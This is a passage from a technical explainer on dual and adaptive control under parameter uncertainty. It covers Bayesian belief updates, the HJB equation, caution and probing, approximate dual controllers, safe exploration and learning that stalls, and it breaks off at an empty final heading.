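When v is zero, both directions look equally good. A controller that acted at discrete times could pick one by convention and keep to it until the next reading. But a Brownian path that touches zero returns there infinitely often within any period afterwards, however short, and each departure requires a new choice. As long as the shaft stays to the right of its target, the record determines the size of v but not its sign. The size equals the distance between the shaft's present position and its rightmost position so far. A controller can therefore follow the rule only by using additional random choices, such as coin tosses, that are not in the record. The rule leads to a version of an equation studied by the mathematician Hiroshi Tanaka.

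Cox and colleagues report that the greatest lower bound on the cost in the problem of Beneš, Karatzas and Rishel is the same for both kinds of control. Strict-sense controls can come as close to this bound as desired but never reach it, so restricting attention to them loses nothing in practice. In *The Resolvent of a Degenerate Diffusion on the Plane*, Karatzas and Ocone later solved the problem explicitly for very general cost functions. They also showed that each starting point uniquely determines the probabilities of the optimally controlled process.

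Explicit solutions of this kind are rare. Cohen and colleagues take the result as a sign that the strong formulation generally has no optimal control either, so they look for controls whose expected cost is within any chosen margin of the lowest possible.

### Two running statistics

Their model has drift θb, where b may depend on the time, the position and the action. Two running totals are enough to describe the belief about θ:

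v = ∫ (b/σ²) dy

γ = ∫ (b/σ)² dt

To see why, consider the likelihood of a small movement dy. Leaving out factors that do not contain θ, it is

exp(θb dy/σ² − ½θ²b² dt/σ²)

Multiplying these likelihoods over time adds up the exponents, so the belief is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(θv − ½θ²γ)

The total v gives the direction of the evidence, and γ gives its amount. For a normal prior, γ is the precision added since the start. The formula works for priors of any shape, although Cohen and colleagues' proofs require θ to be bounded. If the prior is uniform on [0, 1], σ = 1, and the shaft moves by 1.5 while the agent applies a voltage of 1 for one unit of time, then v = 1.5 and γ = 1. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.58, and the variance falls from 0.083 to 0.077.

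The average speed of learning follows from a short calculation. For any function g of v and γ, define

Dg = m ∂g/∂v + ∂g/∂γ + ½ ∂²g/∂v²

The expected rate of change of g is then (b/σ)² Dg. The current estimate m is itself a function of v and γ, and since the agent cannot expect its estimate to rise or fall, Dm = 0. Differentiating this identity with respect to v gives

D(∂m/∂v) + (∂m/∂v)² = 0

From the formula for the belief, ∂m/∂v is the variance P. So DP = −P², and the variance has drift

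−(b/σ)² P²

This agrees with the discrete-time rule that each action adds its square to the precision. The equation for the variance also has a random term, equal to b/σ² times the belief's third central moment times the innovation. This term is zero for a normal belief, but when the belief is skewed it can make the variance rise temporarily after a surprising observation.

The 2023 preprint gives a different drift, −(b/σ)² m²(m₂ + m²), where m₂ is the expected value of θ². This does not follow from the identity Dm = 0, which the preprint proves. If θ were known to equal 1, the variance should stay at zero, but the printed formula would make it negative. A later manuscript by Cohen and colleagues repeats the error. Their main theorems are unaffected because they do not use the formula.

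### The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

The two statistics turn the problem into one whose state is fully visible, consisting of y, v and γ. In continuous time, the cost-to-go equation becomes a partial differential equation, the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman* (HJB) equation. For a motor with σ = 1 and b = u, and a cost rate of 2y² + 2u², it is

∂J/∂t + 2y² + ½ ∂²J/∂y² + minimum over u of { 2u² + mu ∂J/∂y + u ∂²J/∂y∂v + u² DJ } = 0

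Inside the braces, 2u² is the price of effort and mu ∂J/∂y is the benefit of moving the shaft in the expected direction. The mixed derivative appears because a single surprise changes the position and the belief together. The last term, u² DJ, is the effect of learning. For any given position, J is a concave function of the belief, as in the discrete-time problem, so DJ is never positive. If 2 + DJ is positive and u is within its limits, the best action is

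u = −(m ∂J/∂y + ∂²J/∂y∂v) / (2(2 + DJ))

The value of information therefore reduces the effective penalty on effort. With DJ = −0.5, for example, the controller penalizes each unit of u² by 1.5 instead of 2.

Nobody has proved that the general equation has a solution with all these derivatives. Cohen and colleagues therefore use *viscosity solutions*, which may have kinks. Where a solution lacks derivatives, the definition uses the derivatives of smooth functions that touch it from above or below.

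They also use controls that stay constant between fixed times. Such a control avoids the circularity because the agent chooses each action from the current y, v and γ and then holds it. Switching between these controls at the fixed times is harmless, so dynamic programming works. The proof then places the unknown quantities in order:

lower function ≤ weak value ≤ strong value ≤ limit of the piecewise-constant values

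The weak value cannot exceed the strong one because the weak formulation allows more controls, and the piecewise-constant values cannot be below the strong one because fewer controls are allowed. As the intervals between decisions are repeatedly halved, the upper limit of the piecewise-constant values satisfies one half of the definition of a viscosity solution. A suitably constructed lower function satisfies the other half. A comparison theorem shows that a function satisfying the first half cannot exceed one satisfying the second, so the lower function, the weak value, the strong value and the upper limit are all equal.

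Allowing extra randomness therefore does not lower the optimal cost in this model, and a controller that updates its action often enough can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The theorem does not specify how often the controller must update, because this method of proof gives no rate of convergence.

### A robot in a wind tunnel

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a robot that moves along a line while random gusts push it. The effectiveness θ of its motor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The noise level and the horizon are both 1. The penalty is 2y² + 2u² per unit of time plus 5y² at the end, where y is the robot's position and u is the control, so the robot should stay near the centre without using much energy.

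They compared three controllers. The adaptive controller approximately solves the HJB equation. The certainty-equivalent controller uses the current mean of θ, while the "naive" controller keeps to the prior mean, 0.5, throughout. The last two rely on the solution for a known θ, which is

u = −(θf/ρ) y

where ρ = 2 is the price of effort and f satisfies

df/dt = θ²f²/ρ − 2, with f = 5 at the end

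In both versions of the paper, the second equation has ρ² where it should have ρ. At θ = 0.5, this error would make the initial response to a given displacement about 23% too strong. If the program contains the same error, both benchmark controllers performed worse than they should have, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the adaptive controller.

To solve the HJB equation, Cohen and colleagues trained a neural network to satisfy it at randomly chosen points. A grid would have been rather inefficient in four dimensions (time, position and the two statistics). Each layer of the network had 512 nodes, and training took about 16,000 rounds of 7,500 points each.

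The adaptive controller had the lowest expected cost from the initial uniform belief, but only by a small margin. A second comparison fixed the time at 0.1, the position at 1 and the mean of θ at 0.52, and varied the remaining variance from about 0.065 to 0.08. Updating the estimate lowered the cost, and planning for future learning lowered it further. Cohen and colleagues call the advantage over certainty equivalence substantial, but in the later manuscript all the plotted costs in this comparison lie between about 9.0 and 9.3, so the three controllers differ by at most about 3%.

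Learning during the run could reduce the expected cost only slightly, because it cannot do better than knowing θ from the beginning. With the corrected equation and a start at the centre, a controller that knows θ has an average expected cost of 4.60, while the naive controller has 4.83, so the possible reduction is less than 5%. Starting from y = 1, the figures are 9.13 and 9.70, a possible reduction of about 6%. Running the motor also provides little information in the time available. The initial variance is 1/12, so it falls on average at a rate of only u²/144, and holding a voltage of 1 for the whole run would reduce it from 0.083 to about 0.077.

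The network's accuracy matters when differences are this small. Training stopped with an error measure below 0.001, but this measures how nearly the network satisfied the equation at the sampled points and does not bound the error in the costs. The example confirms that certainty equivalence is not optimal, but a problem with a longer horizon or less noise would better test how much adaptive control can reduce costs.

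### Beliefs with no finite summary

The two statistics are enough because θ multiplies a known quantity. Suppose instead that an agent searches for an object at an unknown position θ on a line. When it looks at position u, it receives a signal that weakens with the distance between u and θ. Each place the agent looks contributes a differently shaped likelihood, and in general no fixed number of running totals can describe the combined likelihood.

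Cox and colleagues extended the theory to such problems. They allow the drift to be an infinite sum,

h = u₁θ + u₂θ² + u₃θ³ + …

where the agent chooses the coefficients within limits that keep the sum finite. If the sum stopped at a fixed power, the earlier method would still apply, with more statistics. With infinitely many terms, J must be a function of the entire probability distribution.

With a discount rate β, the HJB equation then sets βJ equal to the minimum over actions of the sum of the current cost rate and half the second derivative of J in the direction in which a surprise moves the belief. Moving in that direction raises the probability of values of θ that imply more drift than average and lowers that of the others. The equation has no first-derivative term because the belief does not change on average. When the agent is certain of θ, the belief stops changing and J is the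 lowest cost rate divided by β.

The main theorem still holds, so the strong value, the weak value and the limit of the piecewise-constant values are equal and form the only continuous viscosity solution. The cost may also depend nonlinearly on the belief, so the agent can be penalised directly for remaining uncertain. In exchange, the theorem assumes that neither the cost nor the drift depends explicitly on y, which excludes the robot example. Cox and colleagues believe their method could cover that case too.

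An equation over all distributions is hard to solve numerically. Pontryagin's *maximum principles* give conditions that an optimal solution must satisfy along its own path, so J need not be computed for every possible belief. Péron and colleagues used one for the motor of unknown sign, but only after replacing the random position and belief with approximate averages. Their controller re-solved this simplified problem at each of 100 stages, using the latest observations. It performed about as well as dynamic programming on small problems and remained practical with several states to control.

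*A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the randomness in a model where the hidden state moves continuously but measurements arrive at discrete times. The agent can choose both how to steer and what kind of measurement to take. Its belief about the state shifts and spreads out between measurements, then jumps according to Bayes' rule when one arrives.

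One method computes the belief forwards in time and an *adjoint* U(x) backwards from the end. U(x) assigns a future cost to each possible hidden state x. The average of U over a belief is a linear function of that belief. Like a plan's cost in a finite problem, it touches the concave cost-to-go J at the current belief on the optimal path and lies on or above J elsewhere. At each moment, the agent chooses the action that minimises the current cost plus the expected rate of change of U, averaged over the belief.

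In the numerical method, particles represent the belief, and a polynomial or neural network represents U. The program uses the current U to choose actions, simulates many runs, adjusts U to fit the resulting costs, and repeats. U depends only on a window of recent observations, which keeps the computation manageable. The maximum principle gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for optimality, so the program may converge to a policy that is only locally optimal.

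*Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating a lower bound on the best possible cost. The bound comes from giving an imaginary controller information that the real one lacks, as in the comparison with a robot that knows θ. A suitable penalty for using the extra information can tighten the bound. A policy whose cost is close to the bound has little room for improvement, however the program found it. The new method also trains U directly to reduce the simulated cost.

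The experiments included problems with up to 100 dimensions and problems in which the agent chose its measurements. All used linear systems with Gaussian noise, where a mean and a covariance describe the belief exactly, so they do not test the method on beliefs with several peaks. The computed lower bounds also contain numerical errors, so Bayer and colleagues treat the bounds as diagnostics unless those errors are controlled.

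## Choosing an approximate controller

Engineers who cannot solve the Bellman equation have to leave part of it out. The simplest controllers ignore uncertainty or future learning, while others approximate both but need more computing time. A small example shows how much each omission worsens performance.

### One belief, several actions

An agent wants the output y = θu + e to equal 1 and pays the squared miss. The noise variance is 1, and the belief about θ is normal with mean m = 0.5 and variance P = 1. The expected cost of an action u is

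(mu − 1)² + Pu² + 1

where the last term comes from the noise. The certainty-equivalent action makes the first term zero, so u = 1/m = 2. But the second term is then 4, and the expected cost is 5. The cautious action minimises the whole expression:

u = m / (m² + P) = 0.4

Its expected cost is 0.64 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.8. Doing nothing costs 2, so an agent that trusted its estimate would do much better to switch the system off.

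Now suppose there are two periods. In the last one the cautious action is optimal, and substituting it into the cost gives

1 + P′ / (m′² + P′)

where P′ = 1/(1 + u²) is the variance left by the first action and m′, the new mean, is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1 − P′. Averaging over m′ numerically gives the following expected costs:

| First action | Variance left | Cost now | Cost next period | Total, two periods | Total, ten later periods |
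|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 3.80 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 (cautious) | 0.86 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 3.55 | 19.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 3.54 | 19.0 |
| 1.3 | 0.37 | 2.81 | 1.51 | 4.33 | 17.9 |
| 2 (certainty-equivalent) | 0.20 | 5.00 | 1.39 | 6.39 | 18.9 |

Over two periods, the best first action is about 0.51. It improves on the cautious action by less than half a percent, whereas acting cautiously reduces the loss by 2.84 compared with certainty equivalence.

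A longer horizon changes the ranking. The last column assumes that the agent learns only from its first action, then uses the cautious action for its new belief ten times. The best first action is about 1.3, and even the certainty-equivalent action beats the cautious one. The exact figures are only a guide, because the agent would also learn from later actions and so would not have to learn everything from the first.

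### Caution and probing as parts of the cost

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, split the approximate expected cost of an action into three parts:

- The *deterministic* part is the cost if the estimates were exact and there were no noise.
- The *caution* part comes from present uncertainty and future disturbances. The agent cannot remove these before it acts, but its action determines how much they matter.
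- The *probing* part comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the agent makes its later decisions.

In the two-period example, the three parts are roughly (0.5u − 1)², u² plus the noise, and the average of P′/(m′² + P′). The last falls from 0.80 at u = 0 to 0.39 at u = 2. Certainty-equivalent control minimises only the first, deterministic part, cautious control minimises the sum of the first two, and a dual controller minimises the sum of all three.

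Bar-Shalom and Tse tested this on a two-period problem with

x′ = ax + bu + c + v

where only the gain b was unknown. In their first case, the deterministic part was lowest at u = 2.53. The caution part rose with u and the probing part fell, and their sum with the deterministic part was lowest at 1.33. They then searched for the true optimum by simulation, with 10,000 runs for each action they tried, and found it at 1.63. The approximation was therefore somewhat too cautious.

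Five controllers were compared with the optimum in seven cases, four of which show the range of results. A "fixed plan" controller accounts for present uncertainty but plans its future actions as a fixed sequence, which it revises after each observation.

| Case | Certainty-equivalent | Fixed plan | Dual | Best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort expensive | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.35 | 17.23 |
| Effort cheap | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
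| Expected gain of zero | 24.10 | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |
| First position free of charge | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.605 |

When the expected gain was zero, the first two controllers did nothing in the first period and learned nothing. Two more sophisticated learning algorithms, by the economists Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow, did the same. Only the dual controller probed, which reduced the cost by 22%. In the first two cases, the fixed plan was already within 0.3% of the optimum.

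The last case should have suited the dual controller, because the first position was not penalized and probing therefore added little penalty. The best action was 0.85, more than twice the certainty-equivalent action of 0.34, but the dual controller chose 0.08 and did worst. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that no algorithm was always best. They attributed the fixed plan's good results to the short horizon and to accidental learning.

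### When probing pays, and when it backfires

Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, tried a longer horizon with a simplified version of the dual controller. The output had to stay near zero for nine periods and then reach a target in the tenth. A distant target makes a good estimate of the gain valuable, because any error in it is multiplied by a large final action. The average costs over 100 simulations were:

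| Final target | Parameters known | Certainty-equivalent | Fixed plan | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.4 | 9.67 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 5.65 | 32.0 | 46.5 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

With a target of zero, the dual controller did slightly worse than the fixed plan. With a target of 1,000, the dual controller's cost was about 1.2 times that of a controller that knew the parameters, while the fixed plan's cost was 17 times that baseline.

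In a second experiment the system had more memory, so a disturbance in one period carried over to the next. With a target of 10, the dual controller now did worse than the fixed plan, with an average loss of 20.5 against 15.9 over three batches of simulations. Norman traced this to poor initial estimates. In one run the true gain was 1 but the first estimate was 0.157. The dual controller therefore chose a probe of −8.1, which moved the system more than six times as far as its model predicted. The loss in that run was 47.7, against 12.4 for the fixed plan. This risk is general, because a controller has to calculate the expected loss from a probe using the same estimate that the probe is meant to correct.

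Norman also computed the first action for Bar-Shalom and Tse's first case with different horizons. It rose from 1.75 with two periods to 3.10 with sixteen. Not all of this increase is probing, because an early push also improves more of the later positions when the horizon is long.

In *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985), Bar-Shalom recommends sorting problems by whether caution or probing dominates, to find those where a sophisticated algorithm should improve control substantially. An algorithm he developed with Carl Wenk, for systems whose parameters belong to a short list of possibilities, also indicates in advance whether the likely improvement justifies the extra computing. A cruder check, which works for any system, is to compare a simple controller with one that is given the true parameters, as with the robot in the wind tunnel.

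### Implicit methods

Flayac and colleagues divide approximate dual controllers into two families. *Implicit* methods approximate the Bellman equation, so an incentive to probe arises from the calculation itself. *Explicit* methods solve a simpler problem and add a separate incentive to probe. Implicit methods have the firmer theoretical basis because they are designed to reproduce what the optimal controller would do.

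The oldest implicit method, which Tse and Bar-Shalom developed in the 1970s, expands the cost around a single predicted path. Klenske and Hennig describe it in modern terms and extend it to nonlinear systems. At each time step the controller:

1. takes a candidate action and predicts the next state;
2. calculates the certainty-equivalent path from there to the horizon, as if the estimates were exact and there were no noise;
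3. runs the filter along this path to predict how uncertain it will be at each later step;
4. approximates the cost of that uncertainty by a quadratic formula, which allows for later corrections;
5. adds this to the cost of the path, and repeats the whole calculation for other candidates until it finds the cheapest.

The third step works because the approximate filter, like the exact one for y = θu + e, can predict its variances without the future observations. The last step takes most of the computing time because every candidate needs a new path and new variances.

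Klenske and Hennig compared this dual controller with certainty-equivalent control and with a controller that received a bonus for reducing uncertainty. In one test, a cart on an uneven rail had to stay still at first, could then move without penalty for several steps, and finally had to follow a path precisely. The certainty-equivalent controller reached the final stage with a poor model. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, when movement was penalized, while the dual controller waited until it could move without penalty. Over 50 runs, the average costs were 1.96 for the dual controller, 2.49 for certainty equivalence and 2.64 for the controller with the bonus. A controller that knew the parameters had a cost of 1.75.

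In another test, the controllers assumed that the parameters drifted. The cart passed one bump and stayed near a second, but the bonus controller kept incurring costs to update its estimate of the first. Its average cost was 84.9, against 1.62 for the dual controller and 1.76 for certainty equivalence. The bonus controller did worse than certainty equivalence in all four tests, although a different weight on the bonus might have helped. The dual controller had the lowest cost in every test, but its lead over certainty equivalence was large compared with the variation between runs only in the first cart test.

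A second implicit method replaces the single path with a tree of possible futures. Arcari, Hewing and Zeilinger (2019), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, divide the horizon into a few steps with learning and a longer remainder without it:

1. From the current state, draw several possible values of the unknown parameters and the noise, and calculate the next state for each.
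2. At each of these new states, update the belief by Bayes' rule and draw again from the updated belief.
3. After the chosen number of steps, stop updating and plan a fixed sequence of actions for the rest of each branch.
4. Choose all the actions in the tree together so as to minimise the average cost, allowing a different action at each branching point.
5. Apply the first action, observe the result and build a new tree.

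This is a form of *rollout*, which optimises the first few decisions and assumes that a simpler policy then takes over. If the calculations are exact, rollout improves on the simpler policy. The samples are awkward to generate because they must come from updated beliefs, which depend on actions the computer has not yet chosen. Arcari and colleagues therefore draw standard normal numbers once and shift and scale them to match the belief at each point of the tree.

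In a test of the method on the motor of unknown strength, the shaft started at 5 and the true strength was 3. The prior had a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, so even the sign of the strength was in doubt. The controller tested the motor immediately, and after two steps its estimate was 3.1 with a variance of 0.07.

The second test was a car in a valley, with engine power and the pull of gravity both uncertain. For some parameter values, the car could drive straight up the hill, while for others it first had to swing backwards to gain speed. In 250 simulations, the certainty-equivalent controller often failed to reach the top within 40 steps. A controller that updated its beliefs but did not plan for learning usually succeeded, sometimes after a failed attempt. The tree-based controller succeeded on its first attempt in almost every run. It planned to swing back, observe how the car responded,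 and then decide when to start climbing.

That tree had five samples at each point and three learning steps, so it had 125 branches. With ten learning steps, it would have almost ten million. A small tree is also risky because the optimiser can fit its plan to a few samples that represent the belief badly.

### Why a fixed plan does not probe

*Model predictive control* is widely used in industry because it handles limits on speeds, temperatures and other quantities directly. At each step a computer chooses actions for the next several steps, applies the first one, takes a measurement and plans again. Most versions plan a fixed sequence of actions. For the two-period example, the expected cost of such a sequence is

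(0.5u₁ − 1)² + u₁² + 1 + (0.5u₂ − 1)² + u₂² + 1

The first action, u₁, does not appear in the cost of the second period. The best plan is to use 0.4 twice, at an expected total cost of 3.6. The controller will revise the second action after observing the first result, which lowers the expected cost to 3.55. The plan ignores this revision, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4. If the system had a position that carried over between periods, u₁ would affect later costs by changing that position, but the plan would still omit the value of the information gained from u₁.

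A scenario tree avoids this problem by letting later actions differ between branches. An explicit method keeps the fixed sequence and changes the objective:

1. For a candidate sequence, predict the path of the system from the current estimates.
2. Calculate how much information the path would provide. For y = θu + e, this is the sum of the squared actions divided by the noise variance.
3. Minimise the predicted cost minus a weight times the information, or plus a weight times the remaining variance.
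4. Apply the first action, update the estimates and plan again.

This needs little more computing than ordinary model predictive control, but someone has to choose the weight. Suppose the agent in the example minimises

(0.5u − 1)² + u² + 1 + λ / (1 + u²)

where λ is the price of each unit of remaining variance. A price of 0.43 produces the best first action for two periods. To produce the action of 1.3 that was best with ten later periods, the price has to be 5.8. A constant weight will therefore usually be too low at the start of a long task, or too high near its end. In principle, the weight should equal the marginal value of information, but calculating that requires the cost-to-go that the method is supposed to avoid.

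Engineers often tune the weight by simulation. Some instead require each plan to provide a minimum amount of information, but Flayac and colleagues warn that there may then be no plan that satisfies all the constraints. They justify the added term by treating accurate estimation as a second goal with its own cost. The optimal controller for the combined problem minimises the control cost plus the best achievable estimation error, and an information term approximates that error. This explains the form of the objective when accurate estimates are valuable in themselves, but it does not settle how to choose the weight when they matter only as a means to better control.

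### An exploration term with a fixed weight

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control*, use an objective without a tuned weight. Their paper, from May 2026, concerns an electric car that should travel at its most efficient speed, which depends on unknown wind, load and rolling resistance. The controller minimises

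(next speed − predicted best speed)² + variance of the predicted best speed

Both terms come from the expected squared distance between the car's speed and the unknown best speed. To estimate them, the controller keeps several sets of parameter estimates and predicts how each would change after a candidate action. The spread of these predictions represents the uncertainty.

However, the derivation does not show that one is the right weight. By the earlier identity for m² + P, an observation cannot change the expected squared distance between a given next speed and a fixed unknown. The controller still has an incentive to explore because it assumes that the next measurement will equal its current prediction. Under that assumption, the variance falls while the average estimate hardly moves. In effect, the method gives the remaining variance a weight of one. This weight is correct in the earlier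 matching problem with one further decision, but it may be too low if the agent will use the knowledge many times.

The method's main advantage is speed. The objective is a sum of squares, so the controller can replace the nonlinear predictions with linear approximations, solve a simple least-squares problem and repeat. This took 0.082 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.79 milliseconds for a general-purpose solver. On a vehicle's embedded processor connected to a simulated car, the longest calculation took 0.083 milliseconds. In that test, the controller followed the best speed as it changed from 25 to 20 and then to 30 metres per second.

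In simulation, the accumulated speed error was 131, compared with 392 for an older version of the method that takes a single gradient step. The accumulated regret was 0.47, compared with 2.99 for the older version. Dong and colleagues also tested extremum seeking, which constantly perturbs the system to find the direction of improvement. It kept oscillating around the best speed. They did not test a certainty-equivalent controller, so the results show the benefit of solving the optimisation problem accurately but don't isolate the benefit of exploring. They left the stability of the complete system for future work.

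### Exploring within safety limits

A probe that is cheap on average may still crash a vehicle. In April 2026, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, presented a method that treats each informative manoeuvre as a proposal that must pass two checks. At each planning time, their controller:

1. plans an ordinary path for the task;
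2. generates informative manoeuvres of different lengths, each paired with a backup that continues the task without exploring;
3. rejects any pair in which either part fails a safety check;
4. rejects any manoeuvre whose predicted extra cost would take the total spent on exploration over a fixed budget;
5. carries out the remaining manoeuvre with the highest score, which favours large and early reductions in uncertainty, or follows a safe backup if none remains.

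An information weight still shapes the proposed manoeuvres, but it no longer determines whether the vehicle carries them out. The method also replaces the prior with bounds. For each unknown parameter, it starts from an interval that must contain the true value and discards values inconsistent with the measurements.

In simulations of a quadrotor with unknown air resistance, the safety check covered every parameter value in the interval and every disturbance up to a known size. The quadrotor reached its goal in 9.96, 11.64 and 11.54 seconds in three environments, compared with 10.78, 11.76 and 11.70 seconds for a controller that learned only from its ordinary flight.

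Naveed and colleagues also simulated a racing car with unknown tyre grip:

| Method | Lap time (s) | Time on informative paths (s) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 244.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Learning from ordinary driving | 77.1 | 0 | 99.45% |
| Information term, weight 0.1 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 99.65% |
| Information term, weight 0.4 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 99.97% |
| Information term, weight 2 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 99.99% |
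| Checked manoeuvres | 76.4 | 10.5 | 99.95% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from learning about the grip. Deliberate exploration saved another 0.7 seconds with the checks, but made the lap slower at every weight without them. The controllers with an information term kept exploring for most of the lap, long after further knowledge of the grip had stopped being useful.

The controller checked the car's safety probabilistically, by simulating each manoeuvre 1,000 times with random parameters and disturbances and calculating an upper bound on its probability of failure. In a separate test on a slippery track, when the permitted probability was 1%, it chose a manoeuvre that had not failed in any simulation, and the car then drove for eight seconds without violating a limit. When the permitted probability was 5%, it chose one that had failed in 22 of the 1,000 simulations, and the car exceeded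 its tyre-force limit. The same happened at 10%.

The guarantee applies to each planning step separately and assumes a distribution within the bounds, so the risk over a whole lap can be higher. The budget limits the predicted cost of exploring, which may differ from the actual cost. In Norman's bad run, the probe's predicted cost was also low.

### Comparing the methods

The numerical comparisons favour a cautious controller for a short task with a reasonable estimate of the gain. A dual method is more promising when the expected gain is close to zero, or when a later decision depends heavily on knowledge that ordinary operation won't provide. Computing time, prior knowledge and constraints narrow the choice further.

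| Method | Computing cost | Prior knowledge needed | Constraints | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent control | Very low | An initial estimate | Easy to include, but only as reliable as the estimate | Large errors when the estimate is poor |
| Cautious control or a fixed plan | Low | Mean and variance | Easy to include in a fixed plan | Actions too small to reveal much, sometimes until learning stops |
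| Local expansion | Moderate, with a new path for each candidate action | Mean and covariance | Not part of the standard formulas | Wrong value for a probe when the estimate is poor |
| Scenario tree | High, growing exponentially with the learning steps | A distribution to sample from | Limits on actions, but no guarantee for limits on the state | Too few samples or learning steps |
| Predictive control with an information term | Moderate | An estimate and a model of what each path reveals | Limits on actions and on the predicted path | Too much or too little exploration because of the weight |
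| One-step objective of Dong and colleagues | Low | Several initial estimates | None in the published version | No allowance for the number of later decisions |
| Checked manoeuvres of Naveed and colleagues | High, with a safety check for each proposal | Bounds on parameters and disturbances | A safety check before every manoeuvre | Little exploration if the bounds are wide, and no valid guarantee if they are wrong |

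## Recognising and preventing a stop in learning

When its estimate of the gain is uncertain, a cautious controller acts weakly. Weak actions provide little evidence about the gain, so the estimate can stay uncertain. Engineers call this self-sustaining failure the *turn-off phenomenon* because the control signal fades as if the controller had been switched off. Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971) gave an early account of it.

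### How a cautious controller turns itself off

Take the earlier system y = θu + e with a target of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The cautious action is u = m/(m² + P). Suppose now that the gain θ drifts, which adds q to the variance of the belief between observations. Substituting the cautious action into the Kalman formula shows how much variance one observation removes:

P²m² / [(m² + P)² + m²P]

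This is always less than m². If q is larger than m², the variance therefore rises at every step, whatever the controller observes.

With m = 0.2, P = 1 and q = 0.1, the first action is 0.19. If the estimate stayed at 0.2, the action would fall to 0.12 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. With m = 1, each observation removes enough variance to offset the drift, and the action settles at about 0.65.

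The estimate usually doesn't stay where it is, and its movements tend to make matters worse. When P is much larger than m², the weight on the innovation is close to m, so

m′ ≈ m × (1 + innovation)

The action is so weak that the innovation is almost pure noise, so each update multiplies the estimate by roughly 1 + noise. This leaves the estimate unchanged on average, but a percentage rise and an equal percentage fall don't cancel. An innovation of 0.5 followed by one of −0.5 multiplies the estimate by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For normal noise with variance 1, the estimate typically shrinks by about a fifth at each step, and the action shrinks with it.

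A controller can therefore turn off permanently even when the gain is constant. Each action adds its square to the precision, and if the actions shrink steadily, their squares have a finite sum. A lucky disturbance may raise the estimate enough to restart the controller. A larger target also helps. With a target of 2, the typical factor is about 1.2 instead of 0.8, so the estimate tends to recover.

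DTU Compute's slides likewise associate turn-off with a small gain or control signal, and recommend cautious control only when the parameters are constant or nearly so. However, constant parameters do not fully prevent turn-off. Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985) studied it in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, using a simplified helicopter vibration model with unknown but fixed parameters.

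### An uninformative price

Learning can also stop while the agent is acting vigorously. Suppose a seller knows that expected demand at price p follows one of two curves:

2.6 − 1.6p or 1.4 − 0.4p

The seller observes the quantity sold, which is expected demand plus noise of variance 1. Both curves give an expected demand of 1 at a price of 1, so sales at that price provide no evidence about which curve is right.

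Let b be the probability that the seller gives to the second curve. The myopic price, which maximises expected revenue in the present period, is

(2.6 − 1.2b) / (3.2 − 2.4b)

At b = ½ this is exactly 1. The seller charges 1, learns nothing, still has b = ½ and charges 1 again. If the second curve is true, the best price is 1.75 and would bring in 1.225 per period, but the seller keeps earning 1. If the first is true, the best price is 0.81 and the seller gives up 0.056 per period. Average sales match what the seller expects, so nothing in the sales figures looks wrong.

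Learning can also stall when the starting belief is only close to ½. At b = 0.6, the myopic price is 1.07 and the two curves differ by only 0.08 units. At that price, it would take about 300 periods to raise the odds in favour of the true curve by a factor of 2.7. Near ½, each observation multiplies the distance between b and ½ by about 1 + 0.18 × noise, so this distance typically shrinks, as the turned-off controller's estimate does.

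Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analysed a version in which each customer either buys or does not. The probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the curves again cross at a price of 1. The myopic seller charges 1 when the second curve has probability 2/3. They prove that, with linear curves like these, the seller's belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it.

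The chance of getting stuck follows from a short argument. Let the seller start at even odds. If the second curve is true, its probability cannot fall to zero in the long run, and it cannot rise past 2/3, so it must converge to 2/3. If the first curve is true, the probability converges to either 0 or 2/3. Since observations cannot change a probability on average, the chance s of ending at 2/3 satisfies

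s × 2/3 = ½

so s is 75%. The seller always gets stuck when the second curve is true, and half the time when the first is.

This trap requires a belief at which the myopic price equals the uninformative one, and some problems have no such belief. In another example, where the demand curves were S-shaped, the myopic price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changed, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95. The myopic rule then found the true curve exponentially fast.

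With more than two possible curves, the seller has to estimate both the intercept and the slope. Den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, prove that certainty-equivalent pricing then has a positive probability of never converging to the best price. In their proof, an unlucky start keeps the price at its permitted maximum for ever. A manager would probably notice that and raise the maximum, but the paper's simulations suggest that prices can also settle at a wrong value inside the permitted range. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, prove that this happens in a related model with one unknown. The estimates are drawn to an uninformative fixed point that does not depend on any limit on the actions.

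### When stopping is optimal

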